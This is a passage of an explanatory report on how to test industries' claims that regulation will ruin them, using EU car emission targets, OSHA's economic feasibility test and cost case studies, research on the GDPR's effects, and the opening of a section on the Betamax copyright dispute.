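European carmakers have made a related argument about carbon dioxide. A converter can't remove it, so a carmaker has to sell cars that burn less fuel or none. A 2023 EU law required average emissions from new cars to fall by 55 percent from 2021 levels by 2030 and by 100 percent by 2035, which would in effect end sales of new gasoline and diesel cars. An earlier law had set a cut of 15 percent for 2025. A company that misses its target pays €95 per car sold for each gram per kilometer over the target.

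In September 2024 Luca de Meo, then head of Renault and president of the carmakers' association ACEA, said that the industry might have to pay €15 billion in fines for 2025 or give up making more than 2.5 million vehicles. At €95 a gram, €15 billion equals about 15 grams over the limit for each of the roughly 10.6 million cars sold in the EU in a year. The gap was plausibly that large at the time, but de Meo's figure assumed that electric cars' share of sales would stay the same. It rose from about 14 percent in 2024 to about 17 percent in 2025, as carmakers brought out cheaper models.

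The EU softened the target before anyone could test the prediction. In 2025 it let companies average their emissions over 2025, 2026 and 2027, so a company could make up for missing the target in one year by beating it in another, and none would owe a fine for 2025 alone.

The warnings about 2035 were more drastic. Ola Källenius, head of Mercedes-Benz and ACEA's next president, said in August 2025 that the European car market could collapse if the ban went ahead. That December the European Commission proposed lowering the emissions cut required in 2035 from 100 to 90 percent, with carmakers offsetting the rest through low-carbon steel and cleaner fuels. It also proposed averaging the 2030 target over three years. Both changes needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments.

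Unlike catalytic converters, which nobody had mass-produced in 1970, electric cars were already on sale across Europe when the EU adopted the 2035 rule. The carmakers' doubts were about whether enough people would buy them, at what price, and where drivers would charge them. A successful prototype can't resolve those doubts. Sales in countries with different taxes and charging networks would be better evidence, as would the profit that carmakers earn on each electric car.

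Some companies also objected to the relief. Volvo Cars, which had invested heavily in electric models, argued that the EU should not disadvantage companies that had prepared for the 2025 target. Leventhal had worried in 1973 that Ford could be disadvantaged in the same way.

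## Checking a claim that the cost cannot be paid: workplace health rules

A firm may know how to meet a standard and have enough time to do it, but still say that the expense would put it out of business. In US workplace health law, a rule's legality can depend on that claim, so OSHA and the courts have had to work out how to test it.

### The legal test

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, OSHA must set the limit for a toxic substance that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review, traces that phrase to Senator Peter Dominick, who feared that the original bill would let officials "close every business" in the country.

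Courts later had to decide how many closures would make a limit infeasible. In 1978 OSHA cut the amount of lead allowed in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic meter. The new limit covered more than 40 industries, and both unions and companies sued. In the leading decision, *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1981), the D.C. Circuit held that a limit is economically infeasible if it threatens "massive dislocation" to an industry or imperils its existence. A limit can be legal even if it is a heavy burden and closes some firms. But it must not threaten the industry's competitive structure, so a limit that left only one of 50 competing firms in business could be infeasible even if the product stayed on sale.

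OSHA has to support its conclusion with a reasonable estimate of the cost and evidence that the industry will probably survive. In the lead case, the court told OSHA to reconsider whether several of the industries could comply. There was some reason not to accept the agency's conclusions on trust. Ten days before OSHA issued the lead standard, its head, Eula Bingham, told a steelworkers' conference that it was "phony" to call safety rules inflationary. The court thought Bingham had served the agency poorly, but it did not find illegal bias.

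In 1978 OSHA also limited cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or brown lung, a disease that had disabled an estimated 35,000 current and retired mill workers. Textile companies argued that, besides showing that the limit was feasible, OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between its benefits and its cost, which the agency put at $656.5 million. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). Justice Brennan wrote that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already placed workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable.

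An industry can't defeat a workplace health limit by proving that the costs outweigh the benefits, so its lawyers have to argue that the limit would come close to ruining the industry. An official should expect such claims even when the real complaint is that the rule is wasteful.

In *North America's Building Trade Unions v. OSHA* (2017), the D.C. Circuit appeals court applied the same test to silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs of people who cut stone or concrete. OSHA had lowered the limit to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, half the old limit for factories and a fifth of the one for construction sites. The companies relied on consultants' studies that put the cost to foundries far above OSHA's estimate. The judges upheld the limit because OSHA had substantial evidence and had answered the objections. They did not decide whose figures were better, so the ruling shows only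 that OSHA's estimate was defensible.

The test still applied in 2026, although the law behind it was being challenged in court. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Produce Companies Challenge Work Safety Agency’s Oversight* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which the companies asked a federal court to block all of OSHA's safety standards, arguing that Congress gave away too much of its lawmaking power. OSHA's response, *Defendants’ Brief in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss or Transfer* (2026), cites the cotton dust ruling throughout. The Supreme Court declined to hear a similar case in July 2024, though Justice Thomas dissented and Justice Gorsuch would have taken it (Insurance Journal, 2024). These lawsuits challenge OSHA's general power to issue safety standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate". The words "to the extent feasible" are in a separate clause on toxic substances, so a win for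 the companies might not settle what happens to the feasibility test.

Courts have also abandoned Chevron deference, the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. In July 2026 an appeals court threw out an OSHA rule on recording mental illness, and Guillén (2026), in *How a refinery fire ended a 25-year-old national mental health rule*, reported that the end of Chevron deference may have decided the case. The feasibility test is less exposed to this change because judges wrote it themselves, before the 1984 Chevron decision.

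### The screen

OSHA starts by estimating what an average establishment would pay each year. If equipment costs *K*, lasts *n* years, and the interest rate is *r*, its yearly cost is

*K* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ).

OSHA adds running costs, such as filters, air tests and medical checks, then divides the total by the establishment's yearly revenue and by its yearly pre-tax profit. The share of revenue is the price increase that would cover the whole cost if customers kept buying as much. The share of profit is how much of its profit the establishment would lose if it could not raise prices.

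OSHA normally presumes that an industry can pay for a rule if the cost is below 1 percent of revenue and 10 percent of profit. If the cost exceeds either threshold, the agency looks at the industry more closely. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and neither marks the point at which firms close. OSHA points out that profits often vary by more than 10 percent from year to year.

The $60,000 kiln in the pottery example costs about $8,200 a year by this method. A pottery with sales of $200,000 and a profit of $25,000 would pay about 4 percent of its revenue and 33 percent of its profit, so an official would have to investigate further.

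The two percentages are linked by the profit margin:

cost ÷ profit = (cost ÷ revenue) ÷ (profit ÷ revenue).

OSHA estimated that the silica limit would cost hydraulic fracturing companies 0.56 percent of revenue and 7.94 percent of profit. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a profit margin of about 7 percent, so a firm with $10 million in sales would earn about $705,000 and pay $56,000 to comply. A firm with a 10 percent margin reaches OSHA's revenue and profit thresholds at the same cost, while a firm with a lower margin reaches the profit threshold first.

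A much more extreme example comes from OSHA's *Economic Feasibility*, a chapter of its analysis of a 1999 proposal to prevent injuries from lifting and repetitive work. Of the 343 industries that OSHA screened, only men's and boys' clothing stores had compliance costs above 10 percent of profit. The average store made a profit of $721 a year, or 0.1 percent of sales, which implies sales of about $721,000. Any cost above $72 a year would exceed that threshold.

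The proposal would have lowered the average store's profit to $613. The difference of $108 is 15 percent of profit but only about 0.015 percent of sales. OSHA then looked separately at the stores that would actually have to act, because they had no prevention program and an employee was likely to be injured within ten years. They would pay an average of $404 a year, which OSHA calculated as 0.06 percent of revenue and 61.9 percent of profit. (Dividing $404 by $721 gives 56 percent, and the chapter's text does not explain the difference.)

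OSHA concluded that the stores could pay, even though the cost was more than half of their average profit. Raising prices by 0.06 percent, or three cents on a $50 shirt, would recover the whole cost. OSHA also suspected that the profit figure was an anomaly, which is plausible because a family shop can report almost no profit if its owners pay themselves a salary. If the average was in fact $721, many of these stores were already in serious trouble, and the rule would have been a small part of it. Congress overturned the final rule in 2001, so OSHA's conclusion was never tested.

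OSHA's 2006 limit on hexavalent chromium, a cancer-causing metal compound, required many more of these closer reviews. According to *OSHA’s Feasibility Policy*, the cost exceeded 1 percent of revenue in nine industries and 10 percent of profit in 22. In many of them, firms rarely did the expensive work, such as welding or plating, and could give it up. Only six industries depended on chromium, and after studying them in more detail, OSHA decided that they could afford the cost too.

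An industry might reasonably complain that the agency that wants the rule also judges whether the industry can afford it. The Harvard note examined four health standards, on cadmium, butadiene, chromium and silica, and found that technological feasibility determined how strict each limit was. Economic feasibility did change some details. For example, OSHA let industries that would have lost at least 20 percent of their profit meet a weaker air limit for cadmium and protect workers with respirators.

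### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC, the plastic used in pipes, flooring and cable insulation, from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at one of its PVC plants had died of a rare liver cancer. The legal limit at the time was 500 parts of gas per million parts of air. OSHA proposed a new limit of no detectable vinyl chloride.

The industry said it could not survive the proposed vinyl chloride standard. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard* quotes a speaker it does not name as saying that any limit below 50 parts per million would be "uneconomic and all but impossible to meet" and "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". One company said its engineers believed it could not meet the proposal and keep its plants running.

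OSHA's technical consultant put the cost at about $1 billion, including new equipment, running costs and the replacement of lost production capacity. Industry estimates of the jobs at stake reached about two million because they assumed that PVC production would stop and that the firms that made things from PVC would fail as a result. Such an estimate shows how much harm a shutdown would do, but it isn't evidence that one would happen.

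On October 4, 1974, OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million, against its consultant's advice, and allowed firms up to seven years to finish the engineering work. Manufacturers challenged the limit in court and lost.

*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, reports that the firms complied within about 18 months. Most of the solutions they used had been discussed before the rule. Firms sealed leaks, improved ventilation, changed the design and chemistry of their reactors and automated work that had exposed employees to the gas.

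The important surprise was stripping, a process that removes the vinyl chloride still trapped in PVC after it is made. Without stripping, the gas escapes later as workers dry and handle the plastic. Stripping drives it out inside closed equipment, where the plant can collect the gas and reuse it. A company was selling the process within a year of the rule. Other new production methods almost eliminated the need for workers to climb into reactors and clean them by hand, which had caused some of the worst exposures. These methods also raised productivity, and the firms that developed them earned money by licensing them.

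A later survey of the industry put actual spending at between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of the consultant's estimate. Costs rose and the industry lost some production capacity, but the Office of Technology Assessment found little evidence of financial strain or of customers being unable to get the product.

OSHA did soften its proposal, so we can't tell from the outcome whether plants could have operated with no detectable vinyl chloride. But the statement about liquidation got a clearer test than most existential claims, because it covered every limit below 50 parts per million and the industry survived a final limit of 1 part per million.

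The case is less reassuring as a model for regulators. When OSHA made its decision, no plant had shown that it could reach 1 part per million, and the agency had no cost estimate of its own. Its officials were right about the outcome, but they badly underestimated how easy compliance would be, and they could have overestimated it instead.

### Predicted and actual costs of eight rules

The Office of Technology Assessment examined eight OSHA rules, including the one on vinyl chloride. For most of the health rules, it studied one heavily affected industry. The amounts are in dollars of different years, so they can't be added.

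| Rule and industry | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978, textile mills | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead, 1978, recycling smelters | $150 million in equipment | At most $20 million by 1994, without full compliance |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984, hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more |
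| Formaldehyde, 1987, foundries | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year |
| Grain dust, 1987, elevators and mills | $41.4–68.8 million a year | Not measured |
| Power presses, 1988 | $49–77 million a year, with larger savings | Almost no firm used the new option |
| Window-cleaning and maintenance platforms, 1989 | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

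The predictions are OSHA's, except the one for vinyl chloride. In six of the eight cases, all but power presses and platforms, industry representatives argued that compliance would cause unworkable problems. In five of those six, firms complied without the predicted damage. The office had picked mostly controversial rules, where such warnings had the best chance of being right. Still, OSHA had already rejected or dropped stricter versions of some of these rules, including a cotton dust limit for yarn making that was half as high, so the warnings about those versions remain untested.

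Complying with the cotton dust rule cost less than a third of what OSHA had predicted, mainly because OSHA had assumed that mills would add covers and ventilation to their old machines. Foreign competition was pushing the mills to modernize, and many bought new machines that were faster and gave off less dust. They would have bought some of these machines even without the rule. OSHA had also overestimated how many workers were exposed. Foundries avoided much of the predicted cost of the formaldehyde rule by switching to resins that contained less formaldehyde, which were already on sale when OSHA made its estimate. But the foundries that did install ventilation paid considerably more for it than OSHA had expected.

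The number of foundries was already falling quickly because of weak demand and foreign competition when the formaldehyde rule was introduced. The study found no evidence that the rule caused more than a few closures.

Lead is the exception. The companies in the study melt down old batteries to recover the metal, and OSHA had expected them to rebuild much of their equipment, but few did. They relied on respirators, protective clothing and washing facilities instead, and in 1994 lead levels in the air at most plants still exceeded even the old limit of 200 micrograms. Enforcement was lenient. One of the new technologies that OSHA had counted on was used at only one US smelter, which went bankrupt in the mid-1980s.

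The price of lead also fell sharply after 1979, just as the smelters faced new pollution rules from EPA. Many small independent smelters closed. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the losses would have been considerably worse if the industry had spent what OSHA predicted. The surviving smelters stayed open partly because nobody made them comply in full, so the low figure in the table does not refute the smelters' warnings.

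### Where the screen misleads

OSHA screens one rule at a time, so it underestimated the combined burden of its own lead standard and EPA's rules. Five rules that each take 8 percent of a firm's profit would all pass the screen, but together they would take 40 percent. An assessor should add up the costs of the rules that take effect within a few years of each other, then check whether one piece of equipment could satisfy several of them.

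The choice of baseline can also hide costs. OSHA assumed that half the cost of controlling silica for the most exposed foundry workers was the cost of meeting the old limit, and left that half out. This is the right way to measure the effect of the new limit, but a foundry that had ignored the old limit would have to pay both halves at once.

Industry averages do not show which firms are most likely to close. OSHA included hydraulic fracturing in a wider group of oil and gas services. The group's average passed the screen, but small fracturing firms exceeded the thresholds, as did very small foundries. The court accepted this because the law protects industries, not each firm in them. A town whose only foundry is very small needs the figures for very small foundries rather than the industry average.

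Cost as a percentage of profit is meaningless for a firm that is losing money. If the firm loses $50,000 a year and a rule costs $5,000, the result is minus 10 percent, which is below the threshold but doesn't show that the firm can afford the rule. A better measure is how long its cash will last. A young company with $2 million in the bank that loses $100,000 a month has 20 months left. A rule that costs it $5,000 a month shortens that to 19 months, and one that costs $100,000 a month shortens it to 10.

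Spreading the cost of equipment over its life also assumes that the firm can borrow the money. A pottery that could afford $8,200 a year will still close if no bank will lend it $60,000. Small textile firms raised this worry about the cotton dust limit, but the effect turned out to be modest. Loan offers and refusals are better evidence of whether a firm can borrow than profit figures are.

The share of the cost that customers will pay is the hardest thing to judge. The screen covers the two extremes, in which they pay all of it or none. The real outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1 and the cost is 1 percent of revenue, OSHA expects prices to rise and output to fall by about 1 percent each, so customers bear most of the cost.

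OSHA argued that oil field service companies could recover their costs under the 1999 proposal by charging 0.45 percent more, because they serve local markets and have specialized skills. Lead smelters could not raise their prices this way, because buyers could get lead from producers around the world. Even a small cost per pound had to come out of the smelters' profit, and when the price of lead fell, there was little profit left to cover it.

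## Checking a claim that a business model will end: the EU's data protection law

Lead smelters had to pay for new equipment but could still sell lead. Companies that sell targeted advertising need information about the people they target, so a law that lets those people withhold it could leave the companies with little to sell. The European Union adopted such a law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018.

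### What the law requires

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser to recognize it later. The law applies to firms anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. A firm needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, and regulators have told websites that consent is the most suitable one for them. Users have to opt in, and the site must first tell them what it wants the data for and which other companies will process it.

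People can also ask a firm to show, correct, delete or transfer their data. Firms have to secure the data, keep records of how they use it and report breaches. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

How much a website could lose depends on how many visitors refuse cookies and how much less advertisers pay to reach those visitors. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites research showing that the price of an ad falls by about half without a cookie. Suppose a site earns $100 from ads shown to 100 visitors. If ten of them refuse, it earns $95, and if all of them refuse, it earns $50. A site that costs $80 to run could cover its costs if ten visitors refused, but not if all of them did.

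The second figure is less certain than the first because researchers measured the price difference while advertisers could still track most people. If advertisers could track nobody, they might pay more for anonymous ads or spend the money elsewhere.

### What industry predicted

When the European Commission proposed the law in January 2012, it said that a single set of rules would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year. The DMA, a British association of direct marketers, disagreed. Its *Details of the proposals' impact* estimated that complying would cost companies an average of £76,000 each and that British industry would lose up to £47 billion in sales.

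These figures came from a survey that the Future Foundation carried out for the association, according to Home of Direct Commerce's *New legislation to overhaul data protection rules across Europe*. Dividing the total by the average gives about 620,000 companies, so the £47 billion may be the survey average scaled up to a large part of British business. That average is doubtful, because London Economics (2013) found in a survey for the UK's data protection regulator that 87 percent of companies could not estimate what the proposals would cost them, and that 40 percent did not fully understand any of the ten main provisions. Lost sales also overstate the harm to the economy, because a customer who never gets one firm's mailing may buy from another.

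Other studies from 2013 predicted damage to the wider economy. *The Impact of the Data Protection Regulation in the E.U* (Christensen, Colciago and colleagues, 2013) expected significant costs for small and medium-sized firms that rely on information, partly because they would need more staff. *The Economic Importance of Getting Data Protection Right* (Bauer, Erixon and colleagues, 2013), published with the US Chamber of Commerce, estimated the effect on GDP with a standard model of world trade. The consulting firm Deloitte forecast lost output and jobs.

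These are all predictions of cost rather than ruin, so an industry's survival can't refute them. London Economics (2017) made a narrower prediction that was easier to test. It concluded that the UK regulator's strict reading of consent would reduce the amount of data available. That reading ruled out any form of opt-out and required firms to name every third party relying on the consent.

The stronger claim, that businesses built on personal data could not survive the law, needs different evidence, such as whether those businesses closed, whether new ones opened, and whether investors kept funding them and advertisers kept buying from them.

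### Apps

The most alarming figures come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect.

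The apps that left the market were about a third of all apps but had only 3.3 percent of total usage, so Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that developers never launched. After the law took effect, the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent, and their share of total usage fell almost as much, by 45.3 percent. This suggests that the law prevented successes and failures alike. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, they would have dropped the weakest ones, and usage would have fallen much less than the number of apps. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations did fall somewhat less, by 40 percent. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps.

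The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected apps everywhere, but the same pattern would appear if the cause had nothing to do with the EU.

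A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused the drop in apps. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, and it then removed those that developers had not updated. It had never removed old apps on such a scale. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no similar drop.

Janßen and colleagues anticipate part of this argument, saying that Google changed its privacy policies too early or too late to explain the sudden exits. They also found that 29.7 percent of apps that asked for sensitive information left within a quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of other apps, and that the apps that left had received fewer updates. Both findings fit the Oxford explanation just as well, because Google was removing neglected apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

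The fall in launches is better evidence against the law, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store. A general slowdown in the app business could have had the same effect, but a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers provides some evidence that the law was responsible. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR probably did keep some apps off the market, but the claim that it eliminated a third of existing apps is much weaker.

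### New companies

Studies of venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for shares, have a comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the study's publisher, reports that monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States. The fall was 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old and about 31 percent for those that depended more on data.

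These percentages measure the change in EU deals relative to US deals, not the share of EU deals that disappeared. If US deals rose from 100 to 120 a month while EU deals fell from 100 to 90, the comparison would show a 25 percent reduction, even though EU deals fell by only 10 percent. The method also assumes that nothing else changed the gap between the EU and the US in 2018. A comparison between the EU and the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes a purely American cause less likely.

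A study's findings can depend on how long a period it covers. In November, ITIF (2018), a US think tank, cited an early version of this research as showing that venture capital invested in EU technology firms had fallen by more than 50 percent since May. ITIF said that this confirmed predictions that the law would hamper European firms. When the researchers studied a longer period, they found that the harm was greatest in the first six months and that only some of it lasted through the next six.

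A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that US investors led 20.63 percent fewer EU deals a month, again relative to deals in US companies. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98 percent, but that result was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. US investors became more likely to join deals led by an EU investor, which offset part of the loss. Foreign investors apparently found it hard to judge what the law would cost a young company and relied on local partners who knew more.

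The law seriously harmed Europe's start-ups, which got a quarter fewer deals than they would otherwise have had, but the industry survived.

### Websites and advertisers

Many firms measure their online sales with software that relies on personal data, which makes it easy to exaggerate the law's effect on revenue. If 10 of a shop's 100 customers refuse tracking but still buy, the software records 90 sales even though the shop made 100.

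*Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) found that Adobe's analytics software recorded 12 percent fewer page views and 12 percent less revenue from EU users of 1,084 online firms after the law took effect. The paper separated sales the firms had lost from sales the software had stopped recording by using the fact that visitors who remained in the data viewed more pages and spent more per visit, which suggests that less valuable visitors had refused tracking.

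*Balancing act*, a policy brief that Goldberg wrote for the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that between 0.6 and 11.7 percent of users did not consent. The lower-bound estimate of the real revenue loss is 0.4 percent, or about $360 a week for the average firm. The true loss could be considerably larger, because the estimate leaves out the cumulative effect of marketing. But anyone who quotes the 12 percent as lost income is counting customers who stayed but were no longer recorded.

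A larger study, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), covered 6,387 websites. Weekly visits were down 4.88 percent after three months and 10.02 percent after 18. The losses were concentrated among the smallest sites and those that people visit for pleasure. Nearly a quarter of the sites eventually gained visits.

Advertisers also adjusted. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses data from a company that places ads on travel websites in many countries. After the law took effect, the company could observe about 12.5 percent fewer consumers than it otherwise would have, as London Economics had broadly predicted. But the share of remaining consumers it recognized on later visits rose by 8 percent, so it could follow them more reliably.

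The likely reason is that some people had protected their privacy by deleting cookies. Each time they returned, they looked like a new visitor, which made the data less accurate. Once they could opt out, they disappeared from the data, and advertisers could see more clearly which ads led to purchases. Over time, advertisers bid more for the consumers who remained. Aridor and colleagues estimate that the company's advertising revenue fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. One company's experience can't show what happened to others, but it shows why a company that loses an eighth of its data won't necessarily lose the same share of its income.

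The law had a sharper effect on the intermediaries that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and other services. Johnson and colleagues recorded which of these vendors more than 27,000 websites used during 2018. The table shows the changes from before the law took effect. Concentration measures how far the largest vendors dominate.

| | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
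| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites tended to keep the largest vendors and drop the small ones. Google's share rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent immediately after the law took effect, according to SIEPR. The recovery by December may look more complete than it was, because websites had been using more vendors every year and might have kept adding them without the law.

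### Who bore the cost

Most of these studies concern companies that work online, but the law applies to any firm that keeps a customer list. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares EU firms with similar US firms in the same industries, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored about 26 percent less data and used about 15 percent less computing than they would have if they had followed the US trend.

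From these changes, Demirer and colleagues inferred that the law had raised the cost of using data by about 22 percent on average. Data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.08 percent in manufacturing and 0.62 percent in software. Even the software figure is below the 1 percent of revenue at which OSHA would examine an industry more closely. Across the EU, the increase still came to €18.1 billion a year. The DMA had predicted more than twice that for Britain alone, but it counted lost sales rather than production costs, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

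Profits fell by more than would be expected from these costs. In a 2022 working paper, the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared firms that depended on EU customers to different degrees, before and after 2018. They estimated that exposed firms' profits fell by 8 percent and sales by 2 percent. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected, while profits at small ones fell by almost twice the average.

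Most of the other studies show the same division between large and small firms. Demirer and colleagues found that costs rose less at larger firms. Large websites obtained consent more often and lost less revenue. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, concludes that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly at a disadvantage. This is partly because legal advice costs a small firm almost as much as a large one, and partly because website owners may feel safer choosing well-known partners. Some of the worst harm was to firms that did not yet exist in 2018 and had no trade association to represent them.

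### Did the industry survive the law, or avoid it?

Digital advertising kept growing. Janßen and colleagues report that worldwide mobile advertising revenue rose from $80.7 billion in 2016 to $189.2 billion in 2019. Advertisers spent €131 billion on digital advertising in Europe in 2025, 10.5 percent more than the year before, according to IAB Europe (2026), the industry's trade association. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, adds that total spending had risen 16 percent in 2024 and that the 2025 growth extended to all 30 countries the association tracks.

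These totals refute any prediction that the law would end digital advertising in Europe. The law may still have done harm, since the market might have grown faster without it. The totals also don't show how small advertising firms fared. Google and Facebook took 56 percent of the world's digital advertising revenue in 2019, so the total could have risen even if many of their smaller competitors had closed.

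A harder objection to answer is that firms did not fully comply. Most sites that asked for consent made it easier to accept than to refuse, which amounted to an opt-out. Some loaded cookies before the user answered. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law took effect and found little change in how many let other companies track their users.

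Regulators did little about this at first. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Websites and their vendors faced no major fines over cookies until December 2020, when France's regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Websites in countries with a reputation for lenient regulators were more likely to bring back the vendors they had dropped, and did so sooner. In the study of 6,387 websites, the loss of visits grew with enforcement, which suggests that stricter enforcement from the start would have reduced visits further.

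The GDPR therefore resembles the lead standard that many smelters never fully met. The industry's survival is good evidence about the law as regulators enforced it, but weaker evidence about the law as written. Enforcement has since become more serious, with European authorities imposing more than €1.6 billion in GDPR fines by April 2022. The market kept growing after that, so the claim that real enforcement would destroy it now looks doubtful too. The claim is easier to believe about a company whose whole business is selling data about people who have never heard of it. In the survey of German developers, 38 percent of those who earned money from ads reported lower revenue, but almost all of those whose apps sold data to third parties did.

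### What the cost studies leave out

Most of this research measures what firms lost, because lost deals and page views are easier to count than privacy. Janßen and colleagues call their result a measure of the law's cost, which governments can weigh against its benefits. Demirer and colleagues also don't try to value privacy. About an eighth of consumers vanished from the travel company's data, which suggests that many people wanted to refuse and had lacked an easy way to do it, but we can't infer from this how much refusing was worth to them.

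Lawmakers intended some of these losses. They wanted firms to collect less personal data, so a 26 percent fall in storage is partly a success. The closure of an app that could make money only by selling its users' locations is also partly a success. An official assessing a claim of ruin should ask whether the rule is meant to end the activity in question. If it is, the firm may be right about its own future without having given a reason to change the rule.

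CNIL (2025), the French data protection regulator, says that nobody has yet convincingly measured the law's effect on GDP, and warns against overestimating its cost. CNIL enforces the law, so it has reasons to defend it. *Unlocking growth*, a report by Decarolis and Firullo published by the law firm Clifford Chance, is more critical and says that a decade of European data regulation has delivered "at best, mixed results". Neither view supports a claim that the law destroyed an industry.

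### Changing the law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which also covers cookies and other digital rules, including the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving for business at €5 billion by 2029. That saving, from the whole package, is less than a third of what Demirer and colleagues estimate the GDPR adds to production costs in a single year.

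The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which determines how much information the law covers. It would add standards for pseudonymization (replacing names and other identifiers with codes). It also wants to update the rules on third-party cookies and make it easier to train AI on personal data. Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said the changes would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

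Critics on both sides objected to the Council's position. Writing for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) said in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council would make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained that the Council was retreating from simplifying the rules.

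In late October 2026 the Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates members on privacy. If the two agree on looser rules, researchers will be able to repeat the earlier comparisons to see whether the effects reverse. If the GDPR did discourage investors and app developers, some should come back, and the recovery should be strongest among young companies that use a lot of personal data.

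## Checking claims of ruin made by both sides: copyright

Predictions of ruin came mostly from firms in the dispute over the GDPR, but in copyright disputes they come from both sides. Film studios, record companies and authors say that a new technology will destroy them unless the law restricts it, and technology firms say that the restriction will destroy them. One decision can rarely test both claims, because the technology firms' prediction applies only if a court or legislature imposes the restriction, and the rights holders' prediction applies only if it refuses.

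### The video recorder

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony for damages and an order to stop the sale of its Betamax machine, which recorded television programs on cassettes. While the case was in the courts, the film industry also lobbied Congress. On April 12, 1982, Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, told a House subcommittee that the video recorder was to film producers what the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home. He said it would make the industry "bleed and bleed and hemorrhage".

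Valenti supported a charge on recorders and blank tapes, with the proceeds going to the film and television industries, as Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014) explains. This was milder than making the recorder illegal, which Schoen presents as the aim of the speech in *Valenti's "Boston Strangler" Testimony*. The subcommittee had six bills on home recording before it, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Home recording of copyrighted works* (1983). The Congressional Research Service (1984) described the main concern as whether copyright owners should receive compensation. A charge would have left the recorders in people's homes, so a legislator could have asked Valenti how large it had to be to prevent the harm he predicted.

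On January 17, 1984, the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. People could legally tape television programs for their own use, and companies could sell them the machines. Congress never imposed the charge on video recorders either. Because the studios got neither the ban nor the charge, this is an unusually good test of Valenti's prediction.

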